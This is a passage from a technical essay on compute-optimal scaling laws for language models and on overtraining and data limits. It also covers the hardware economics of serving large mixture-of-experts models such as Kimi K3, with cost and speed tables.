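Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction at full scale. They used Gopher's training budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in 4. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run, because it was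 a quarter of Gopher's size.

The comparison is imperfect because the team also switched to a better optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, and because four times as much training text is more likely to include test material. Still, neither seems likely to explain such a consistent gap, and the hundreds of smaller runs support the same conclusion.

### Why the two studies disagreed

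Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. This made training on little data look worse than it was.

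Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. Before making any corrections, they got an exponent of 0.84 on a large web dataset.

1. Counting the computation in the model's final layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, brought the exponent down to 0.71. The omission was about 10% of the total in the larger models but roughly 90% in the smallest.
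2. Shortening the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's warmup was so long that small models spent most of their useful training inside it.
3. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, the fix that Hoffmann's team had thought essential, only moved it to 0.57.
4. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size gave 0.50, even with the learning rate held constant after warmup.

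So the learning-rate schedule was a minor cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives that explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolation from the early stages of training.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan counted parameters. Its simulation starts from the Chinchilla formula, leaves out the embedding tables as Kaplan did, and uses only models as small as Kaplan's. The resulting exponent is between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplan's raw fit had an exponent of 0.88, which a correction for batch size lowered to 0.73. Porian's team started from the raw fit and so had a larger gap to explain. Under either explanation, the discrepancy came from small models, where these details matter most, and Kaplan's largest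 had only 1.5 billion parameters.

The Chinchilla paper had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of its charts and refitted the formula. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla itself. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original authors confirmed, and rounding made the published constants worse. The corrected formula is

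L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the paper.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the listed model shapes, but found that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count they use. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on C4, a public web dataset, and got 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions. But the best ratio depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

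There is also some doubt about the IsoFLOP method, which Meta used to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model. The method fits a symmetrical parabola to each loss curve, but the curves are lopsided. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted Meta's published data and concluded that the method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. By the same arithmetic, the best model for that budget would have had around 650 billion parameters. Yet the mistake wasted only 6.5% of the training compute, worth perhaps $1.4 million. The loss curve is fairly flat near its minimum, so a developer can miss the best size by a wide margin and waste little compute.

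### The rule applied to GPT-3 and to current budgets

GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so the budget is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Solving for N gives about 51 billion parameters, and 20 times that is about 1 trillion tokens. The corrected formula shows what was wrong with the original split:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Total penalty |
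|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.191 |
| Same budget at 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.175 |

DeepMind's scaling formula attributes more than two thirds of GPT-3's avoidable error to having too little training text. By the same formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of the compute. These estimates are rough because DeepMind fitted the formula's constants to its own data and tokenization.

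The switch from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule explains a good part of the stall in dense models. Under the new rule, GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its budget. By Hoffmann and colleagues' table, 175 billion parameters is the right size only at 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times the compute OpenAI used, so budgets had to grow past that point before a larger model made sense. Erdil points out that the switch is a one-time effect. Once developers have made it, the optimal model size grows with budget again, but more slowly than under Kaplan's rule.

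For a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the calculation gives about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. That budget is realistic for a large training run, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, the 2 trillion would be *active* parameters, nearly four times the highest disclosed active count, PaLM's 540 billion.

Part of the gap may be that the developers who publish active counts have smaller budgets. Where the training tokens are public too, it's possible to compare each model with the rule at its own budget:

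| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 84 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 229 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 560 billion |
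| Trinity Large (MoE) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 105 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 120 billion |

Every model here from Llama 2 onwards is smaller than it would be under the rule, some by a factor of 8 or more, though the largest is among the closest to it. Czech and colleagues see a general pattern in which developers overtrain their small and medium models but often keep the largest one in a family near the compute-optimal size. If that also holds for closed models, which nobody outside the companies can check, the biggest of them could have far more active parameters than any open model.

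### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Chinchilla's rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for what the developer later pays to process each token for users. Training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, called overtraining, costs more upfront but makes every answer cheaper.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one formula. They hold the loss fixed and look for the size and training length that minimize

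6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

The second term of the sum, the compute used to run the model, depends only on the parameter count N and on demand. As demand grows, the model that reaches a given quality with the least total compute therefore becomes smaller and is trained on more data. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens in use, a 7-billion-parameter model would save an estimated 17% of total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the estimated best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less compute overall.

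Those examples use Chinchilla's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. Putting the corrected constants into the same objective gives the following sizes for a model as good as Chinchilla:

| Tokens processed in use | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
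| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 9 trillion | 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 41 trillion | 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Shrinking the model from 70 to 50 billion parameters adds only 6% to the training compute, because loss changes little near the compute-optimal size. Halving the model adds 30%, but at 9 trillion tokens of use it still saves about a quarter of the total compute for training and use. Beyond that, the extra training compute rises quickly. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula implies that no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, since the parameter penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's two penalties combined.

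Counting operations also understates how much a smaller model saves, because chips run far below their capacity when generating tokens one at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the model of the same quality that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

#### How far overtraining can go

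The formula's predictions are least reliable for heavily overtrained models, because DeepMind's experiments mostly used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones at up to 1,000, depending on size. They found no point at which extra text stopped helping, but it helped less than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios had predicted. The lower rows of the table above therefore probably underestimate how much training text a small model needs.

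Newer work confirms that fits of this kind extrapolate poorly. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted to models that all had the same tokens-per-parameter ratio did much worse on models with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in those models' losses, and Kaplan's explained 50%. *Skaling* (2026) tests a hybrid formula in which the effects of size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's, instead of adding together. On one large collection of training runs, its errors were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. For the most distant predictions, the two formulas had nearly equal errors.

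#### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Erdil illustrates overtraining with Meta's 70-billion-parameter models. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion in 2024. Training compute rose by a factor of 7.5, from 8.4 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the parameter count stayed the same.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the Llama 3 compute budget could have trained a 229-billion-parameter model with a lower loss. The model Meta trained instead is about as good as a compute-optimal one with 175 billion parameters, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. It took 1.7 times as much compute to train as the 175-billion-parameter model would have, but it uses 60% less compute per token once deployed. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 12.5 trillion tokens, which a service processing 100 billion tokens a day would reach in about four months.

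Erdil argues that before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers mostly tried to get the best model for a given training budget, and that the surge in use afterwards pushed them towards smaller models. This is an inference from the timing and the economics, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained the change, but it fits what Meta did publicly.

The case for training a smaller model on more data is stronger when the model reasons at length or makes several attempts at each problem, because it then generates more tokens per problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training tokens and the number of attempts together, and finds that the best models are overtrained, meaning they are smaller and trained on more data than would be optimal if only training compute counted.

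### When fresh text runs out

These calculations assume that a developer can always find more text. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule requires 41 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. Hoffmann and colleagues' table lists 216 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters.

Suppose a developer with a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has only 15 trillion tokens of good text. Spending the whole budget in one pass over the text would require a model with about 5.6 trillion active parameters. A model with 2 trillion would go through the text about 2.8 times, and an overtrained one with 500 billion would go through it about 11 times. A shortage of text therefore makes overtraining harder and larger models more attractive, which is the opposite of the effect of serving costs.

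When unique text is limited, the best split between parameters and data depends on how much repeated text is worth. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count, in which each further repetition adds less. It discounted surplus parameters in the same way. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) summarizes these as the parameters beyond the compute-optimal model size for the unique text available. Under this law, repeating text and enlarging the model both have diminishing returns, but neither makes the model worse.

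Later experiments showed that repeating data and adding parameters can both make a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. With a 300-million-parameter model, repeating the text lowered the loss for a while and then raised it, because the model had begun to overfit, learning details of its training text that made it worse at predicting new text. Adding parameters under the standard training recipe eventually raised the loss too. The earlier law couldn't have shown this, because its fit left out most of the runs that had overfitted.

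Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for overfitting to the scaling law. They concluded that past a certain number of repetitions, more passes over the text make the model worse, and the compute is better spent on a larger model. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models also overfit. Part of the explanation is regularization, meaning methods that discourage a model from memorizing. One common method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Setting it to 1.0, far stronger than usual, cut the overfitting term by about 70%. A larger model therefore helps when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, if the developer also changes the training recipe.

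*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists the same three uses for spare compute: more passes over the data, more parameters and different regularization. Another use is training several models and combining their predictions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tries to cover both situations with one law by converting each reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh text. The law gives three regimes, in which training is limited by compute, data or model size. Each reused token is worth less fresh text in larger training runs.

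It's unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models. A dataset of 200 million tokens is 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's, and the amount of repetition that does harm could be quite different at Llama 3's scale. Developers can also make up for the shortage of text by generating more. Erdil notes that synthetic data lets them put more compute into each training token, which raises the training budget without a larger model or more scraped text. To the extent that this works, developers have less reason to train bigger models.

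### Sparse models

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, so applying it to the active parameters of an MoE model, as in the 2-trillion example, is an assumption. The experts that are inactive for a given token also store what the model has learned, so the best ratio may be different.

Czech and colleagues include one sparse model in their analysis, a mixture-of-experts model trained on images and text. Its β is about 1.9 times its α, so the best active size grows roughly as C^0.66 and the best number of tokens as C^0.34. With ten times the budget, the best model would have 4.5 times as many active parameters and train on 2.2 times as many tokens, which is closer to Kaplan's advice than to Chinchilla's. Sparsity may not be the reason, because lopsided exponents are common in models that handle more than text. An audio-and-text model in the same analysis has a ratio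 of about 1.6. If sparse language models did scale this way, their active parameter counts should grow faster than the square root of the training budget, and the very high tokens-per-parameter ratios of models like Trinity Large would be harder to justify on training compute alone.

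## How size affects the speed and cost of serving a model

Active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token needs, but a server also has to store the rest and keep fetching them from memory. A large sparse model can therefore be cheap per user when it serves thousands of people at once, but expensive per user when it serves a few dozen. It also needs many chips, and the time it takes to exchange results between them limits how fast the model can generate text.

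### One decode step

Suppose a server is generating replies for 100 people. In each decode step, it adds one token to every reply. For each layer in turn, the processor fetches the layer's weights from stacks of memory beside it, multiplies them by the lists of numbers for the 100 newest tokens, and reads each person's KV cache. If several chips share the layer, they exchange partial results before starting the next one.

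The 100 requests make up a batch, and one fetch of the weights serves all of them, but each request needs its own multiplications. In a small batch, the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step while the weights arrive, so an extra request adds almost no time. Once the batch is large enough to keep the units constantly busy, every extra request makes the step longer.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that a chip fetches weights and calculates at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two. If the batch is large enough to need every expert, the two times are:

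weight-reading time = total parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × batch ÷ FLOP per second

Setting them equal gives the batch at which the limit changes from memory to arithmetic:

batch = (FLOP per second ÷ memory bandwidth) × (bytes per parameter ÷ 2) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

Below this batch size, adding requests makes each token cheaper. Above it, the cost per token stops falling and replies get slower. For a dense model the last factor is 1, so a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion reach the limit at the same batch size. The number of chips also cancels out, since a rack of 72 chips has 72 times the arithmetic throughput and bandwidth of one chip.

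### How many users a sparse model needs

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, is a good example. It stores its experts at 4 bits per weight, or half a byte, and calculates with 8-bit numbers, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. For Nvidia's H100, a chip older than those in the newest racks, Erdil gives 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes (TB) per second. The calculation is then:

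606 × 0.25 × 26.9 ≈ 4,100 requests

A dense model stored at the same precision would need only about 150. Newer chips change the 606 but not the ratio between the two models, which comes entirely from K3's sparsity. Erdil assumes that chips reach 70% of their peak arithmetic speed and 75% of their peak bandwidth. Because these shortfalls are similar, the result drops by only 7%.

With a small batch, the server doesn't need to read every expert. If each token's choice of experts is random and independent, the share of experts that a batch of b tokens uses is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the number of experts divided by the number active per token. For K3, s is 56, so one token uses 1.8% of the experts, 16 tokens use about a quarter and 100 tokens use 84%. The table uses this formula and Erdil's rental price of $2 per H100 per hour to compare K3 with two hypothetical dense models. It counts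 only reading weights and doing arithmetic, both at peak speed.

| Simultaneous requests | Dense, 104 billion | Kimi K3 | Dense, 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.75 | $8.75 | $236 |
| 16 | $0.55 | $3.91 | $14.73 |
| 100 | $0.09 | $1.98 | $2.36 |
| 1,000 | $0.06 | $0.24 | $1.56 |
| 4,100 | $0.06 | $0.06 | $1.56 |

*Hardware cost per million output tokens*

With a single user, K3 costs no more per token than a dense model with 104 billion parameters. With 100 users, it costs over 20 times as much as that model and nearly as much as a dense model of its own full size. It becomes cheap again only with thousands of users. At 50 tokens per second each, 4,100 simultaneous replies add up to nearly 18 billion tokens a day, so only a popular service can run K3 this efficiently.

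Measured costs fall more slowly than this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If fetching the weights had been the only cost, the cost per token would have fallen by a factor of 6.

### What each conversation adds

The formula leaves out the cache that the server stores for each conversation and can't share between users, which becomes expensive to read when the text is long. In Erdil's example, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 KB of cache per token, so the server must read 36 GB to write each new token in a 100,000-token conversation. The weights take 244 GB at 16 bits, so with more than 7 such conversations the server spends more time reading caches than weights. At $2 an hour for each H100, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens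 at any batch size.

K3's designers reduced this cost by using linear attention in most of its layers. Linear attention compresses all the earlier text into a table of fixed size and updates the table at each token, as Chen, Choudhari and colleagues explain in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026). K3 has 69 such layers and 24 with full attention. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of the serving software SGLang, the full-attention layers need about 27 KB of cache per token. The fixed tables take about 54 MB per conversation on each of 8 chips, or 0.43 GB in all.

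Calculated the same way as for Mistral Large 2, K3's caches cost about $0.60 per million output tokens at a context length of 100,000 tokens. That is a tenth of the cost of Mistral Large 2's caches, even though K3 has 23 times as many parameters. For long conversations, the design of the attention mechanism can affect the price more than the size of the model does.

The fixed tables also change the batch calculation, because the server reads and rewrites all 0.43 GB of them for every token it adds to a conversation. At about 1,600 requests, it moves as much data for the tables as for the weights. Including the tables raises K3's cost at 4,100 requests from $0.06 to about $0.20. K3 still needs well over a thousand users before the weights become a minor expense, but beyond that point memory traffic limits it more than arithmetic does.

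### Splitting a model across chips

A model too large or too slow for one chip has to run on several, and engineers can divide it up in different ways.

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among the chips, which all work on the same token at once. Each chip has fewer weights to read, so the step is shorter. But the chips must add up their partial results several times per layer, an operation called an all-reduce, and wait until it finishes. With K3, every chip must also hold a full copy of the compressed cache in the full-attention layers, because that cache can't be divided in the usual way.

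Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. Chips pass on only the output of each run, which is small. A token still has to go through all the layers in order, so no single reply gets faster, but different chips can work on different requests, or on different parts of a long prompt, at the same time. LMSYS divides K3 into eight such stages for prefill, and 91% of the hand-offs happen while the chips are busy with the next piece of the prompt. In its tests, a server arranged this way could process 1.45 to 1.72 times as much prompt text as one that combined tensor and expert parallelism.

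Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips. After the router chooses a token's experts, the server sends the token's list of numbers to the chips holding those experts and collects the results. Each K3 token goes to 16 routed experts regardless of the number of chips, so traffic hardly grows beyond 16 chips. Erdil concludes that expert parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, tensor parallelism gives each K3 user a faster reply but leaves less room for caches, while under expert parallelism the network can limit each user's speed at large scale.

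#### Why more chips eventually make replies slower

Erdil's simplest model of tensor parallelism has two terms. The time to read the weights falls in proportion to the number of chips, while the time to communicate rises with its square root:

step time = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + reading time on one chip ÷ chips

The 4 is the number of all-reduces in each layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes 42 milliseconds to read at 16 bits on one H100, ignoring the fact that it wouldn't fit. For larger numbers of chips, the formula gives:

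| H100 chips | Reading weights | Communicating | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Using more than 26 chips makes the model slower, regardless of budget. Larger models can make good use of more chips because they have more weights to read per layer, but they also have more layers. Erdil finds that a dense model's maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model with ten times the parameters generates tokens about a third as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The fastest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

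Work on K3 confirms that communication between chips is a major bottleneck. LMSYS made software changes that raised the model's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens per second, and the largest group of gains came from faster exchanges between chips. Every chip has to wait for an all-reduce, so each microsecond saved there shortened the whole step by a microsecond. A microsecond saved in work that overlapped with other tasks shortened the step by about a tenth as much.

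### Speed against price

A provider can make replies faster by serving fewer users at once on the same hardware, but each reply then costs more. Erdil's full model adds realistic network speeds, caches and expert parallelism, then searches for the best combination of chips and batch size. The results below assume short texts, customers who pay a large premium for speed, 8-bit weights and speculative decoding (covered at the end of this section).

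| Model | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | H100 chips | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

DeepSeek-V3 has far more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but generates text almost twice as fast at a slightly lower cost. To do so, it needs almost seven times as many chips and four times as many simultaneous requests. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about half as many parameters per token as Llama 3 70B, which alone would suggest a lower cost, but it costs four times as much at a similar speed.

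These are predictions, though Erdil checked an earlier, simpler version against real providers and found that it matched their speeds and prices to within about a factor of 2. LMSYS measured a similar trade-off for K3 on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The system handled as many as 2,633 tokens per second per chip in total, but its total throughput was lower when it wrote more than 86 tokens per second for each user.

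Prompts are cheaper to process than replies because each fetch of the weights during prefill serves many tokens. The cost of a prompt depends mostly on active parameters. Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens when texts are short. Moonshot charges five times as much for K3's output tokens ($15 per million) as for its input tokens ($3 per million). Extra inactive parameters are therefore less of a drawback when a model reads long documents and writes short answers.

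### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

Chips can exchange data much faster within a scale-up domain, a group with links fast enough to let them act almost as one machine. For years the usual domain for Nvidia chips was a server with eight of them, but Nvidia's newer racks join 72. According to Erdil's figures for the H100, each chip can receive 450 GB per second from the others in its server but only 50 GB per second from other servers, and an all-reduce takes about 10 microseconds longer each time the number of servers doubles.

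Those delays add up in a deep model. If the chips in four servers perform two all-reduces in each of K3's 93 layers, crossing between servers adds about 3.7 milliseconds to every step. A service that generates 100 tokens per second has only 10 milliseconds per step, unless it generates several tokens per step.

The size of the domain also determines how much memory the chips can share over fast links. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded K3 and measured its size at 1,561 GB. This is somewhat more than 2.8 trillion weights would take at 4 bits, because some parts use higher precision. The table compares K3's size with several pools of memory. For the GB300, it uses LMSYS's figure of 277 GiB, or 297 GB, per chip. The last row uses the description of Google's TPU 8i in *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an opinion paper from the investment firm Activant Capital.

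| Hardware | Memory | Share taken by K3's weights | Left for caches and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 0.64 TB | does not fit | – |
| 32 H100s (four servers) | 2.6 TB | 61% | 1.0 TB |
| 8 GB300s | 2.4 TB | 66% | 0.8 TB |
| 72 GB300s (one rack) | 21.4 TB | 7% | 19.9 TB |
| 1,152 TPU 8i chips | 331.8 TB | 0.5% | 330 TB |

#### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about the hardware behind AI scaling, argued around the end of 2025 that scale-up domains had been limiting the size of models. In his account, the cost of pretraining and of reading prompts depends mainly on active parameters, so inactive ones add almost nothing to it. When a model writes, though, the chips have to read all the weights and caches in their memory at each step, and a model spread over many domains also loses time passing data between them. This slows reinforcement learning too,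 because the model has to write large numbers of attempts.

Nesov argues that when a model fits inside one or two large domains, adding weights doesn't lengthen each step much, because caches already take up perhaps half the memory and the added weights go in the other half. He concludes that the practical total parameter count should grow about as fast as the memory in a domain. He says models with several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, first for Google and Anthropic, and that OpenAI had to wait until 2026 for enough 72-chip racks.

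The arithmetic behind the claim about extra weights is correct for K3. If the caches in a GB300 rack take 10 TB, each step reads about 11.6 TB, including the weights. Doubling the model's size while keeping its active parameter count fixed would increase that by only 13%. But a model twice K3's size wouldn't fit on eight GB300s.

Nesov's dates are harder to defend if "practical" means only that the model runs. In July 2026, Hyperstack served K3 with its full context of a million tokens on 32 H100s, spread over four ordinary servers, at $64 an hour. Nvidia's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, includes a setup with 32 H200s, also an older chip, that uses tensor parallelism across eight chips and a pipeline of four stages. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Musk, was in use by July 2025. By Nesov's own account, xAI hadn't had the new racks long enough at that point to train it efficiently.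 These examples show that older servers can run such models, but not that they can do so cheaply.

Eight-chip servers can also hold much larger models than before. Leaving aside memory for caches, a server with eight H100s can hold at most 320 billion parameters at 16 bits, while one with eight GB300s can hold about 4.8 trillion at 4 bits. This fifteenfold increase comes entirely from larger memory per chip and lower-precision weights. For a model of K3's size, these changes removed much of the obstacle that Nesov attributes to small domains.

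Even with eight GB300 chips, LMSYS could store only 1.5 million tokens of cache using ordinary tensor parallelism, enough for 15 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. Throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous coding sessions. Dividing the cache by token position, so that each chip stored an eighth of every conversation, raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens. A full rack would have room for about 6,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens if no chip duplicated another's cache.

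Chip count also affects speed. Reading 1.4 TB of weights 100 times a second takes the combined bandwidth of at least 42 H100s, even with no time lost to communication. Erdil similarly argues that because an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its own 80 GB, a service that runs at more than 41 steps per second can't be using all of that memory. On this view, a fast service needs many chips mainly for their bandwidth rather than their memory. This supports Nesov's emphasis on large domains, though for a partly different reason.

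Large domains make multi-trillion-parameter models faster and cheaper to serve at scale, but such models could run without them. A shortage of racks may also explain why closed models apparently shrank in 2023 and 2024, but this is much less certain. Overtraining to save on serving costs would have had the same effect, and without published sizes there is no good way to tell the two explanations apart.

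### What Kimi K3 needs

vLLM recommends at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips for K3. The developers say the model barely fits on an eight-chip B300 server and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 or GB200 chips. vLLM's separate recipe page, *Kimi K3*, also gives a command for running it on two H200 servers, half as many as in Nvidia's guide.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators linked into a "supernode". This is advice about efficiency, though people sometimes quote it as a minimum. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot's reason is that serving benefits from larger groups of accelerators joined by fast links. The batch calculation also supports this recommendation, since an operator with 64 chips can hold enough conversations at once to spread the cost of K3's inactive experts.

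#### Cerebras's account

Cerebras makes chips the size of an entire silicon wafer and keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip itself. This memory is much faster than the separate memory stacks around a GPU, but it holds much less. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses K3 to illustrate how the company would serve a model of this size, and its figures are the company's own.

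Each wafer has 44 GB of memory. If K3 is rounded up to 3 trillion parameters and stored at 4 bits per parameter, each layer takes about 16 GB. A wafer can hold two linear-attention layers, because they need little memory for each conversation. Each full-attention layer gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for caches. The 69 linear-attention layers therefore need 35 wafers and the 24 full-attention layers need 24, for a total of 59.

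The wafers form a pipeline in which the weights stay in place and only each token's intermediate results move between wafers, taking about 2 microseconds per hop. Chieng claims speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for multi-trillion-parameter models. The transfer time is compatible with that claim. A speed of 2,000 tokens per second allows 0.5 milliseconds per token, and 58 hops take about 0.12 milliseconds. But this leaves less than 0.4 milliseconds for all the calculation, and Chieng gives no measured speed for K3.

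Memory limits the number of users. Chieng assumes conversations of 256,000 tokens and 8-bit caches. Halving LMSYS's 16-bit figure gives about 0.14 GB of cache per conversation for each full-attention layer, so 28 GB can hold just under 200 conversations. That is enough to keep 59 wafers busy, since each wafer can work on different requests. A GPU rack, however, can hold thousands of conversations of the same length and precision.

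Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that logic and memory already fill the whole wafer, so adding memory would leave less room for logic. Cerebras plans to stack extra memory on top of the wafer in a system two generations away. Its current hardware suits customers who will pay for very fast replies, and OpenAI uses it for an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fewer bits and several tokens per step

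Quantization makes large models easier to serve because there are fewer bytes to store and read. Erdil's model predicts the effect on Llama 3 70B, again for customers who value speed:

| Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantization, cuts the cost by two thirds but raises the speed by less than half, because it doesn't shorten the communication that takes up much of each step. Quantization helps most when it lets a model fit on one chip or one server. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take 5.6 TB and need three servers of eight GB300-class chips each, instead of one server. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit weights during the later stages of its training, so the released version has no 16-bit original that performs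 better. Quantization can't keep making room for larger models at this rate, since only a few bits are left to remove.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps the large model has to run. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it, and replaces the first one it rejects. Under this rule, the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. Erdil estimates that this would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a cost about 12% higher.

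vLLM raised K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300s. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Each pass yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens for programming and 2.6 for creative writing.

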